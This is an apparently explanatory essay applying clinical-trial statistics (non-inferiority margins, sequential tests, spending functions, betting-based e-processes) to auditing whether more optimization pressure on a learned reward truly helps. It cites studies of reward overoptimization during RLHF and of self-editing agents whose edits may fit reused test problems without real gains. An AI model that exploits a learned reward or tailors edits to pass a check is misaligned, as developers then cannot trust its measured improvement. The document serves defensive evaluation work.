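Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it, so a developer close to the peak can no longer show improvement with any reasonable number of pairs. An audit of 1,240 pairs, which was enough for the step from 16 to 64, would approve the step from 64 to 256 only 4.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a step with no gain. Snyder and colleagues note that any test with a limited number of trials has this problem, since it detects some very small true gains barely more often than guessing would. Human evaluation of machine translation has the same problem. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) cites an analysis by Wei and Jia, who found that telling apart systems of similar quality takes an infeasible number of judgements.

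A developer who insists on improvement will therefore usually stop at n = 64. This gives up 0.0075 of true reward, which is a minor mistake unless even tiny gains are very valuable.

A margin of 0.05 is too loose to exclude the harmful step from 256 to 1,024, which loses only 0.043. An audit of 3,200 pairs, which is feasible, would approve that step about 6% of the time, and a larger audit would approve it more often. With a margin of 0.1, about 910 pairs give a power of 0.9 for the step from 64 to 256, but the same audit would approve the harmful step 40% of the time.

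The margin should depend on how much loss is acceptable. The EMA draft explicitly rejects basing it on what a trial of feasible size can achieve. If such a trial can't meet an acceptable margin, the draft advises acknowledging that the claim can't be demonstrated to the expected standard. The FDA guidance illustrates one way to set the margin with the evaluation of reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials indicated that the existing drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points compared with placebo. The evaluators decided that a new drug must not lose more than half of that benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. For a learned reward, the analogous benefit is the gain over the base policy, which is 0.988 at n = 64. Allowing half of that gain to disappear would be far too generous, and the EMA draft makes the same point about drugs with large effects.

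Developers also have less reason to want a margin here than doctors do in medicine. Doctors may accept a slightly weaker drug because it is safer or easier to take. More pressure on the same learned reward has no such benefit, and best-of-256 takes four times as much compute as best-of-64. The natural default is therefore to require improvement, together with a harm ceiling. If the developer advances only when both tests pass, each test can use the full error rate of 0.025, because a false advance requires passing a test whose null hypothesis is true. A margin makes more sense when the extra pressure is meant to achieve something else, such as when the learned reward measures safety and the developer wants to check that helpfulness hasn't declined. The developer should then have to demonstrate the safety gain as well.

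Small steps need more testing if each one must show improvement. Splitting the step from 16 to 64 at n = 32 produces gains of 0.060 and 0.032, which need about 2,900 and 10,200 pairs, compared with 1,240 for the single step. Small steps also limit the damage from an abrupt drop in true reward, so the developer has to weigh that protection against the extra testing. One compromise is to audit every small step for harm but test for improvement only against a level several steps back.

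### Small losses that add up

Suppose each of ten steps loses 0.02 of true reward, and the developer tests each new level against the one before with a margin of 0.05. Each loss is within the margin, so passing the step is not an error. With about 11,700 pairs per audit, each step has a 90% chance of passing, and after ten advances the model has lost 0.2, four times the margin. A series of improvement tests doesn't have this flaw, because true reward can fall only if one of them wrongly passes a step.

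Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* describes a chain of trials that compare drug A with B, B with C and C with D. Each trial finds no inferiority, yet D is worse than A. The paper's remedy is to use the same high-quality comparator in every trial. In the ten-step example, testing each step against the starting level with the same margin would approve the second step only 19% of the time and the third about once in 800 audits.

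Software makes the problem more pressing because updates are quick and cheap. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a company that keeps proposing changes to a diagnostic model. The model was judged on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update had to be at most 0.05 worse on each measure and better on at least one. In one simulation, every proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered.

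| Comparator for each update | Final sensitivity, steadily declining proposals | Final sensitivity, proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| No updates (original model kept) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Latest approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Original model | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| All previously approved models | 0.778 | 0.799 |

When proposed models steadily got worse, comparing each with the latest approved model let sensitivity fall by 0.073, more than the margin, and specificity by a similar amount. Comparing each with the original model largely prevented this. But that fixed comparator did badly when the proposals rose and fell in quality, because once the approved model was much better than the original, almost any decline still passed. At its worst, the fixed comparator averaged 6.3 bad approvals in a window of fifteen rounds, compared with 0.02 for the latest approved model. Using the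 base policy as the comparator for optimization levels has the same defect, since a model can lose everything it gained and still pass.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. Their procedure tests these comparisons in order, from the oldest model to the newest, and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full error rate allotted to that update. This slows the approval of good updates. In a simulation where each proposal improved both measures by 4 percentage points, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753, compared with 0.771 when the latest model was the only comparator.

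For optimization pressure, this means keeping every approved level available and comparing the next one with all of them on the same current prompts. Unless a test gives a wrong result, the next approved level is then at most M worse than the best of them. Feng and co-authors note in a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), that the earlier error guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same.

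## Looking repeatedly at one level: sequential tests and spending functions

An audit of 1,240 pairs takes a lot of judging, and the answer is sometimes clear after the first few hundred. But stopping an ordinary test as soon as the results look convincing leads to more false advances.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this effect in 1969. Suppose two treatments are equally good and researchers test for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data. According to a table in Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978), they will find a difference at some point in 14% of trials. The figure rises to 19% with 10 looks, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain. The rate grows more slowly than the number of looks because successive tests share most of their data, so their false positives tend to occur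 together.

These figures are for two-sided tests. A developer who advances only on gains, using a one-sided error of 0.025, errs about half as often. With five looks the error rate is roughly 7%, still nearly three times the intended rate.

Pocock also reports a survey of 40 cancer trials. Investigators in 33 of them had analysed results while the trial was running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had no such rule.

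### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed a test between two specific hypotheses that allows a look after every observation. Suppose the null is that judges prefer the higher level of optimization pressure 50% of the time, and the alternative is 60%. A win for the higher level is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the alternative as under the null, and a loss is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. The likelihood ratio is the product of these factors over all comparisons so far. The developer advances when the ratio reaches an upper limit U, holds when it falls to a lower limit L, and otherwise asks for another comparison.

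The limits follow from the permitted errors. Consider every sequence of results that ends in an advance. Each is at least U times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Adding up the sequences gives

1 − β ≥ U × α, so U ≤ (1 − β)/α,

where α is the probability of a false advance and β that of a false hold. Every sequence that ends in a hold is at most L times as probable under the alternative, so

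β ≤ L × (1 − α), and L ≥ β/(1 − α).

Wald's test sets U = (1 − β)/α and L = β/(1 − α). These values are approximate because the likelihood ratio usually jumps a little past a limit instead of landing on it, but the effect on the error rates is small. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the limits are 18 and 0.105. The false-advance rate is then at most 5.6% and the false-hold rate at most 10.5%, by the bounds in Lehmann's textbook section, reprinted in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann* (2012).

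With these limits, the developer can advance after 16 straight wins or hold after 11 straight losses. If the audit is still running at 100 comparisons, the developer advances with at least 63 wins and holds with 49 or fewer.

The average length of the audit comes from another result of Wald's. The expected final value of the log likelihood ratio equals the expected number of comparisons times the average change per comparison. If the true win rate is 60%, the average change is

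0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201.

The log-likelihood ratio ends near ln 18 = 2.89 with probability 0.9 and near ln 0.105 = −2.25 with probability 0.1, so its average final value is about 2.38. Dividing by 0.0201, its average increase per comparison, gives about 118 comparisons. If the true rate is 50%, the same calculation gives about 98. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 210.

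Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that, among tests with error rates no larger, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average at both hypothesized win rates. Lehmann's proof assigns a cost to each observation, a loss to each wrong decision and a starting probability to the null hypothesis. Money already spent on observations can't be recovered, so after each one the tester faces the original problem again with an updated probability. The best policy is therefore to continue while that probability lies between two fixed limits, which is equivalent to continuing while the likelihood ratio lies between two limits.

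The test performs less well when the true win rate lies between the two hypotheses. At a true win rate of 55%, the audit above takes about 160 comparisons on average and ends in an advance 44% of the time. In an example from Lehmann, with hypothesized win rates of 40% and 60% and errors of 0.5%, a fixed test needs 160 observations, while Wald's averages 170 if the true rate is 50%. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this weakness may be why Wald's test never became common in clinical trials, since it could run forever. The test does eventually stop, but it has no fixed maximum length. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* recommends a cap and notes that one of at least twice the expected length usually adds little error.

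The choice of 60% as the alternative also matters. In the five-level example, the step from n = 16 to n = 64 has a win rate of 52.3%, and this audit would approve it only about 16% of the time. The alternative should therefore be the smallest gain worth having, even though that makes the audit much longer.

Finally, the thresholds assume independent comparisons. Judgements of the same prompt are usually correlated, and ignoring such dependence can produce error rates orders of magnitude above the target, according to TU Berlin. Using each prompt only once avoids the most obvious source of dependence.

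### Testing in batches

Judges usually work in batches, so checking after every comparison is often impractical. Group sequential designs test after each batch instead, with stricter thresholds to account for the repeated looks.

Pocock's method (1977) uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks and an overall two-sided error of 5%, each test must reach p < 0.0158, which corresponds to a standardized difference Z (the average difference divided by its standard error) of 2.41 instead of 1.96. With 90% power, the maximum size of a five-look trial is 21% larger than that of a fixed trial. But if the treatment has the assumed effect, the five-look trial often stops early and needs 31% fewer patients on average. The average reduction is 22% with two looks and 33% with twenty, so a developer gains little from more than about five.

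In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that start high and fall with each look. At look k of K, the threshold is c√(K/k). For five looks, c is 2.04 and the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Stopping early requires an extreme result, but the final test is almost as easy to pass as one with no interim looks, so the design barely increases the maximum sample size.

*Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes its use in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo. The monitoring board planned seven looks. At the sixth, the difference in deaths reached 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and after considerable discussion the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the board had met on calendar dates, but the thresholds were calculated for equal numbers of deaths between looks.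 It was also unclear what the thresholds would have been if the board had called an extra meeting.

### Spending the permitted error

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved this problem by fixing the rate at which a trial uses up its permitted error. Let t be the fraction of the planned maximum data collected so far. A spending function α(t) gives the total error probability that the looks up to t may use, rising from 0 at the start to α at t = 1. Two common choices are

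O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The first formula comes from a property of random walks. If the two levels are equally good, the running total of their differences moves up and down without a trend. Once it has touched a fixed line, it is equally likely to be above or below that line at any later time. The chance that it has touched the line by time t is therefore twice the chance that it is above the line at t. Lan and DeMets chose the second formula because it is simple and gives thresholds close to Pocock's.

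For a one-sided error of 0.025 and four equally spaced looks, the two functions give these values:

| Fraction of data, t | Error spent, O'Brien–Fleming type | Threshold for Z | Error spent, Pocock type | Threshold for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000007 | 4.33 | 0.0089 | 2.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.0015 | 2.96 | 0.0155 | 2.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.0097 | 2.36 | 0.0207 | 2.36 |
| 1.00 | 0.0250 | 2.01 | 0.0250 | 2.35 |

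To find the thresholds, the developer works forward. The first, c₁, is the value that Z exceeds with probability α(t₁) when the levels are equally good. The second, c₂, satisfies

P(Z₁ < c₁ and Z₂ ≥ c₂) = α(t₂) − α(t₁).

The two statistics have correlation √(t₁/t₂) because the second includes the data behind the first. Software finds c₂ by numerical integration. With the Pocock-type function, Z₂ exceeds 2.37 with probability 0.0090, but the second look spends only 0.0066 because in the remaining cases the first look has already produced the false advance.

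No threshold depends on future looks, so the schedule can change. Suppose a batch arrives late and the second look happens at t = 0.6 instead of 0.5. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows a total error probability of 0.0038 by then, and the first look has used almost none of it. The second threshold is therefore the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.0038, which is 2.67 instead of 2.96. If the developer skips a look, that look's share of the error remains available for the next one.

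A developer could abuse this freedom by looking more often when the results approach a threshold. DeMets and Lan report that, with either of these functions, looking more than twice as often in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the error.

Changing the maximum sample size is more dangerous, because t is a fraction of that maximum. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* reports simulations of the method the company uses for product experiments. When experiments ran past the planned maximum, false positives rose from the intended 5% to 7 or 8%, even with a published correction. When experiments fell short of it, the rate was 1 to 3%, and they lost some power. An audit that narrowly misses its final threshold therefore can't simply add another batch. Tests based on e-processes need no planned maximum, but one such test had a power of 72.3%, compared with 86.1%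 for a group sequential design, in a simulation with 20 looks in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026).

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the gain, since only unusually good results cross an early threshold. The developer should report a wider interval, for example by using the threshold at that look in place of 1.96.

### When to give up

An audit also needs a rule, called a futility boundary, for stopping when an advance has become unlikely. Statisticians often set this boundary with a second spending function, which divides the permitted probability of missing a real gain among the looks.

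*Spending functions*, a chapter of the manual for the gsDesign software, gives an example with looks at 177, 353, 575 and 875 patients. The trial stops for futility if Z is below −0.90 at the first look, −0.03 at the second or 0.90 at the third. If the treatment has no effect, 83% of trials stop at one of these looks, and the average trial uses 480 patients instead of the full 875. This saving is especially useful on a plateau.

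A futility boundary can be binding, so the trial must stop on crossing it, or non-binding, so the trial may continue. Stopping early for futility prevents some false positives that would otherwise occur later. In the manual's example, the false-positive rate is 0.0227 if the trial always stops at the boundary and 0.0243 if it always continues. With a binding boundary, a designer can lower the thresholds for success to use up this difference, but the false-positive rate will then exceed the permitted level if someone ignores the boundary. Developers often want to continue with a promising model despite a poor interim result, so a non-binding boundary is safer.

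Another way to judge futility is conditional power, the probability that the audit will end in an advance given the data so far. Let d be the expected value of Z at the end of the audit, and c the final threshold. Then

conditional power = Φ((Z√t + d(1 − t) − c)/√(1 − t)).

The 1,240-pair audit for the step from n = 16 to n = 64 can serve as an example, with one interim look halfway and an O'Brien–Fleming-type threshold of 1.97 at the end. The expected gain of 0.092 gives d = 3.24. If the average difference is zero at halfway, conditional power is 31% assuming the expected gain in the remaining data, but only 0.3% assuming no average gain. The developer must therefore choose the assumption in advance. Lan and DeMets add that the conditional power that triggers stopping should vary over the course of the trial.

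The choice of boundary can change the decision, so a developer who picks the boundary after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the result they want. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a myeloma trial as if it had used different designs. At the second interim look, the O'Brien–Fleming-type design would have continued, because the observed hazard ratio of 0.87 was just below its futility limit of 0.88. The Pocock-type design would have stopped, because its observed ratio of 0.88 was above its limit of 0.85.

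### Slow to advance, quick to retreat

A harm boundary stops an audit when the higher level looks worse than the lower one. If the developer is testing saved answers that no user has seen, harm and futility lead to the same action, which is not to advance. The harm boundary matters more when people are already using the higher level or training is continuing from it, because waiting can then do damage and the developer should respond to a loss by returning to the lower level.

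Lan and DeMets recommend asymmetric boundaries for trials against a placebo. Researchers need strong evidence that a drug works, but they don't need to prove beyond doubt that it harms people. DeMets and Lan give the example of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The drugs were unexpectedly harmful, and the trial stopped when fewer than 10% of the expected events had occurred.

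The same reasoning suggests O'Brien–Fleming-type spending for advances and Pocock-type spending for retreats. The next table applies this to an audit of 1,240 pairs split into four equal batches, assuming the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the error rate is 0.025 in each direction.

| Pairs judged | Average gain needed to advance | Average loss that triggers a retreat |
|---|---|---|
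| 310 | 0.246 | 0.135 |
| 620 | 0.119 | 0.095 |
| 930 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 1,240 | 0.057 | 0.067 |

If true reward drops abruptly by 0.2 at the higher level, the Pocock-type boundary triggers a retreat at the first look 88% of the time, compared with 21% for an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary. If the higher level instead raises true reward by 0.092, the Pocock-type boundary triggers a mistaken retreat at the first look in only about three of every 100,000 audits.

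It is much worse at catching gradual decline. For the loss of 0.043 between n = 256 and n = 1,024, it triggers a retreat at the first look only 5% of the time. The main protection against that kind of loss has to be requiring proof of improvement before advancing.

Strict early thresholds delay advances only modestly. The step from n = 4 to n = 16, with a gain of 0.257, would pass at the first look 58% of the time and almost always by the second. Lan and DeMets suggest capping very high early thresholds at about 3.5, which raises the chance of passing at the first look to 85% and hardly changes the later thresholds. Pocock doubted in 1978 that varying the thresholds was worth the extra complexity. It seems worthwhile for a learned reward, because the first batch may not represent the full range of prompts.

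A developer who has kept both versions can easily reverse a retreat, so might accept a false-retreat rate of 0.10. With Pocock-type spending, an average loss of 0.102 at the first look would then be enough to trigger a retreat.

DeMets and Lan stress that monitoring boards treat these boundaries as guidelines and also consider side effects and outside evidence. In an audit, the developer should use this discretion only to decline to advance after the results cross the upper boundary, perhaps because the model has started inventing facts. Declining cannot raise the false-advance rate, but advancing when the results haven't crossed the boundary removes the guarantee on that rate.

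### Counting declines during training

Training teams often use simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed step, when the training loss levels off, or after the evaluation score falls several times in a row. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these in *EvalStop* as a way to save computing time on shared clusters. Their method ends a training run after k consecutive declines in its evaluation score, with k = 2 by default, and keeps the best saved version of the model.

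The tests took place in a simulator. In the main experiment, 200 fine-tuning jobs shared 64 processors, and 80% of the jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found. In the others, which the paper calls healthy, the underlying score kept rising. The simulator added random noise to the scores. EvalStop received a new score after every 15% of training, but no information about which runs were healthy.

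| Rule | Precision (share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing) | Recall (share of overoptimizing runs stopped) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

EvalStop also cut the share of computing time spent on runs past their peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. The comparison is good evidence that fresh evaluations are more informative than training loss, which levelled off at similar points in both kinds of run.

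The 1.5% figure probably understates how often EvalStop stops healthy RLHF runs. The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF run, including the healthy ones, yet its reported false-positive rate is 64.5% rather than 100%. The denominator therefore seems to include the other fine-tuning jobs, whose scores do not peak and then fall in the simulator. Excluding those jobs, EvalStop wrongly stopped about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs.

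This rate depends on how quickly healthy runs improve compared with the noise, so it is not a guarantee like α in a sequential test. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent between evaluations, three successive scores are equally likely to come in any order, and one of the six possible orders is two straight declines. The chance of at least one such sequence is 52% over six evaluations and 77% over ten, however small the noise is. Stopping a flat run loses nothing, but a slowly improving run is nearly as likely to be stopped.

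In the simulator too, precision and recall fell as noise increased. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision was 91.3% and recall 88.9%. At 0.12, they were 81.1% and 69.6%. The declines in overoptimizing runs were between 0.10 and 0.30, so these results give little evidence about detecting smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that correlated or heavy-tailed noise would probably cause more false positives, and that the main test still to be done is on records of real training runs.

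Raising k reduces false alarms but delays detection. At k = 4, EvalStop stopped only 2 jobs, compared with 93 at k = 2, because a run that peaks at 65% of training has few evaluations left. More frequent evaluation helps. Scoring every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the default interval.

Precision also depends on how common overoptimization is. If only 2% of RLHF runs were overoptimizing, and EvalStop still caught 99.3% of them while stopping 2.3% of the healthy ones, fewer than half of its stops would be correct.

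EvalStop also continues a run by default unless its score visibly falls. That is reasonable for allocating processor time among jobs, since the cluster keeps the best version anyway. But when a developer is deciding whether to use a more heavily optimized model, the burden of proof should be on using it. The developer could still treat two declines as a simple alarm that prompts a full audit, comparing the latest version with an earlier one on fresh prompts and using the boundaries above to decide whether to go back.

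## Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

A spending function allows audits at unplanned times, but the developer must still fix the maximum amount of data in advance. People often don't know that maximum, or they change it after seeing results. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 2010 psychology experiment that seemed to show benefits from "power posing". The lead author, who later disavowed the conclusion, said her team had tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking for an effect along the way. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

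Some tests permit this behaviour. They measure evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

### A bet on each pair

Suppose a judge compares answers from two levels of optimization pressure, and the null hypothesis is that the higher level wins at most half the time. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each judgement, they stake a fraction λ of their current wealth on the higher level, at even odds. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The developer may advance as soon as the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error probability α of 5% and 40 for 2.5%.

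With λ = 0.5, eight straight wins bring the wealth to 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, which is above 20, but seven bring it only to 17.1. Each loss halves the wealth, and recovering from a loss takes about 1.7 wins.

With λ = 0.2, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, as in Wald's test of a 50% win rate against 60%. In general, the wealth is the likelihood ratio for an alternative win rate of (1 + λ)/2. Unlike Wald's test, the betting test has no lower limit at which the audit must end. The developer can continue or give up at any time, for any reason.

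Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, proposes that researchers report wealth as their measure of evidence. He suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, while multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. He also points out that an ordinary significance test is an all-or-nothing bet, which pays 1/α if the result is significant and nothing otherwise. A developer therefore can't rescue a failed fixed-size audit by adding another batch, because the failed bet left no money to stake on it, whereas smaller bets would have left some.

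### Why the guarantee holds

Let p be the probability that the higher level wins the next decisive pair, given everything that has happened so far. The expected factor by which the wealth changes is

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2p − 1).

Under the null hypothesis, p is at most 1/2, so this factor is at most 1 and the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1.

Now suppose the gambler stops when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or after n pairs if it never does. Stopping is the same as betting nothing from then on, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. Let q be the probability of reaching 1/α. The final wealth is at least 1/α with probability q and is never negative, so

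q × (1/α) ≤ 1, and therefore q ≤ α.

The bound is the same for every n, so it also covers an audit with no planned end. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. Statisticians call the wealth an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

The proof needs few assumptions. The gambler can use all earlier results to change λ from pair to pair, provided each bet comes before the judgement it concerns. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, show that the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the distribution of the next outcome after seeing the bet, as long as its average stays at the value under test. The outcomes can also be graded scores instead of wins and losses. If the difference D between scores always lies between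 −1 and 1, the gambler multiplies the wealth by 1 + λD, and the guarantee holds without assuming a normal distribution. The guarantee fails if someone sets a bet after seeing the outcome or drops unfavourable pairs from the record.

### Choosing the size of the bet

The choice of λ determines how quickly evidence builds up. Wealth grows by multiplication, so its typical growth per decisive pair is the average logarithm of the factor:

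g = p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ).

Reaching 20 takes roughly ln 20 / g decisive pairs. If the true win rate p is 65%, a bet of λ = 0.5 gives g = 0.0210, and the audit needs about 143 pairs. The best bet is λ = 2p − 1 = 0.3, which raises g to 0.0457 and reduces the number of pairs to about 66. A fixed-size test with the same error rate and 90% power needs about 91 pairs. The betting test usually finishes sooner, but the developer must be willing to judge up to about 135 pairs to have the same power.

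Maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, rather than expected wealth itself, keeps the gambler from risking everything on one pair. At a win rate of 65%, expected wealth grows fastest at λ = 1, when the gambler stakes everything. A single loss then leaves nothing, and the chance of surviving ten pairs is 1.3%. Shafer credits John Kelly with making the case for the logarithm in 1956.

A bad choice of λ reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid. At a 65% win rate, the wealth typically shrinks if λ is above about 0.56, so the developer will often miss a real improvement. The false-advance rate is still at most 5%, because the proof holds for any λ between 0 and 1.

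A developer who doesn't know the win rate can split the starting wealth among several bets and add up the results. The total is still an e-process, because an average of quantities with expected value at most 1 also has expected value at most 1. The table gives the approximate number of decisive pairs needed to reach 20, calculated from the growth formula.

| True win rate | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | A third of the wealth on each |
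|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 598 | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | at most 817 |
| 65% | 119 | 66 | 143 | at most 90 |
| 90% | 40 | 15 | 10 | at most 14 |

The last column assumes that the best of the three bets must reach the threshold alone. That bet starts with a third of the money, so it must grow by a factor of 60 instead of 20. This delays the decision somewhat but avoids the worst outcomes. The developer must choose the shares before seeing any data.

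Another approach is to estimate the win rate from earlier pairs and set the next bet accordingly. Using the fraction of pairs won so far is dangerous, because after three straight wins the estimate is 100% and the next bet is all of the wealth. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate so that no single loss can wipe out the wealth.

### Intervals for the size of the gain

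A developer usually wants to know how large an improvement is, as well as whether there is one. For each possible win rate m, the developer can imagine a separate gambler who bets that the true rate is not m, at odds that would be fair if it were. After each judgement, the developer keeps the values of m whose gamblers have wealth below 1/α. The resulting intervals form a confidence sequence.

An interval excludes the true win rate only if the wealth of the gambler betting against that rate has reached 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most α. With α at 5%, the chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate is therefore at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only if the sample size is fixed in advance.

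The extra protection makes the intervals wider. If each gambler spreads the money evenly over all alternative win rates, the confidence sequence gives an interval from 44.1% to 74.6% after 60 wins in 100 pairs. The ordinary interval is 50.4% to 69.6%, and only this one excludes 50%. After 240 wins in 400 pairs, the confidence sequence gives 51.5% to 68.1%, compared with 55.2% to 64.8% for the ordinary interval.

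A developer can also use a confidence sequence to decide when to give up, stopping once its upper end falls below the smallest useful gain. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials in which a treatment raised the success rate by 3 percentage points when the smallest useful gain was 10. With up to 300 patients in each group, the confidence sequence stopped 14.2% of the trials, while betting directly against a gain of 10 points or more stopped 53.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the direct bet, which allowed a 10% chance of error, while the confidence sequence used a 95% level.

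Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend the method to a fixed pool of items, which would suit a developer with 1,000 saved pairs of answers. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the higher level wins at most 500 of them. If it wins 60 of the first 100, drawn at random, then under the null hypothesis at most 440 of the other 900 can be wins. The chance of a win on the next pair is therefore at most 48.9%, so the gambler can bet at slightly better odds. The conclusion covers only those 1,000 pairs, not new prompts.

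### A betting gate for agents that edit themselves

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) is the closest published application to the decision of how hard to optimize a learned reward. It used a betting test to decide which edits AI agents should keep when they rewrite their own instructions. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, working on two sets of arithmetic problems (GSM8K and SVAMP) and a set of science questions (ARC-Challenge).

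In each round, another model proposed an edit to the agent's instructions. The gate compared the old and new versions on up to 40 problems and bet only on problems that exactly one version solved. It used λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 20. The alternative, greedy acceptance, kept any edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. A separate set of 120 problems then measured whether each accepted edit had helped.

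In the controlled experiments, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known, large improvement. On GSM8K, greedy acceptance kept about three edits per run. When tested on separate problems, 42% of these edits brought no gain with the 1.5-billion model, and 30% brought none with the 3-billion model. The gate kept only the real improvement in each run and made no observed false commits in five runs with each model. A fixed-size paired test did just as well, so the result supports pairing and demanding proof more than it supports betting in particular. The gate used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

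The second set of experiments had no planted improvement, and the agents' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run on GSM8K, of which 72% to 100% were false. With each of the two smaller models, the gate kept only one edit in three runs, or 0.3 per run. The paper reports a false-commit rate of 33% for these cases. A single edit can't be one-third false, so the rate is presumably an average over the three runs, and each model's one edit was false. The finding of no false commits therefore applies only to the controlled experiments.

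The gate is conservative partly because its audits are small. At λ = 0.5, reaching 20 takes at least eight more wins than losses, which is a lead of 20 percentage points on 40 problems. When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap whose removal was worth about 18 points, the gate gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 18.

This gate is unsuitable for small increases in optimization pressure, even with more data. In the five-level example, the step from n = 16 to n = 64 has a win rate of 52.3%. At that rate, a bet of 0.5 loses money so quickly that the gate would approve the step less than 9% of the time, however many pairs the developer collected. With the best bet, about 0.046, approval takes around 2,800 decisive pairs on average.

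The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 100 useless edits, the gate could accept five of them on average, and limiting errors across the whole series requires additional rules. Reusing the same 40 problems could also let edits tailored to them win without being better in general. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question that the theorem does not cover. A developer auditing a learned reward can avoid this problem by using fresh prompts for each decision.

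### The price in power

The e-process keeps the same threshold however long the audit lasts, so it has less power than a test designed for a known maximum length. Sokolova and Sokolov measured the difference in simulated drug trials, comparing the e-process with a group sequential rule that used an O'Brien–Fleming boundary recalibrated for each schedule. The success rate was 30% without the drug and 45% with it, and each group had up to 200 patients. The permitted false-positive rate was 2.5%, so the e-process had to reach a wealth of 40.

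| When the analysts looked | Power, group sequential | Power, e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 5 planned looks | 87.0% | 68.6% |
| 5 looks at random times | 86.8% | 67.9% |
| 20 planned looks | 86.1% | 72.3% |
| After every pair of patients | 10.0% | 75.0% |

The order reverses in the last row. Sokolova and Sokolov say this happens because the boundary becomes extremely strict when analysts look at the data continuously. But the group sequential rule had a false-positive rate of 4.3% in that row, well above its target, and a flaw in its test statistic fits the numbers better.

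The rule divides the observed difference by a standard error estimated from the same data. If the first two patients on the drug both respond and the first two without it don't, the estimated standard error is zero, the statistic is infinite, and the trial stops no matter how high the threshold is. This happens 4.4% of the time if the drug has no effect and 9.9% of the time if it works, almost exactly the reported false-positive rate and power. If these were the only early stops, the average trial would have 180.4 patients per group, and the reported average is 180.2. The calibration seems to have raised the threshold until only these accidental stops remained. A random-walk approximation gives a correctly set O'Brien–Fleming boundary a power of about 86%, even with continuous looks. The reversal is therefore not a good reason to prefer an e-process.

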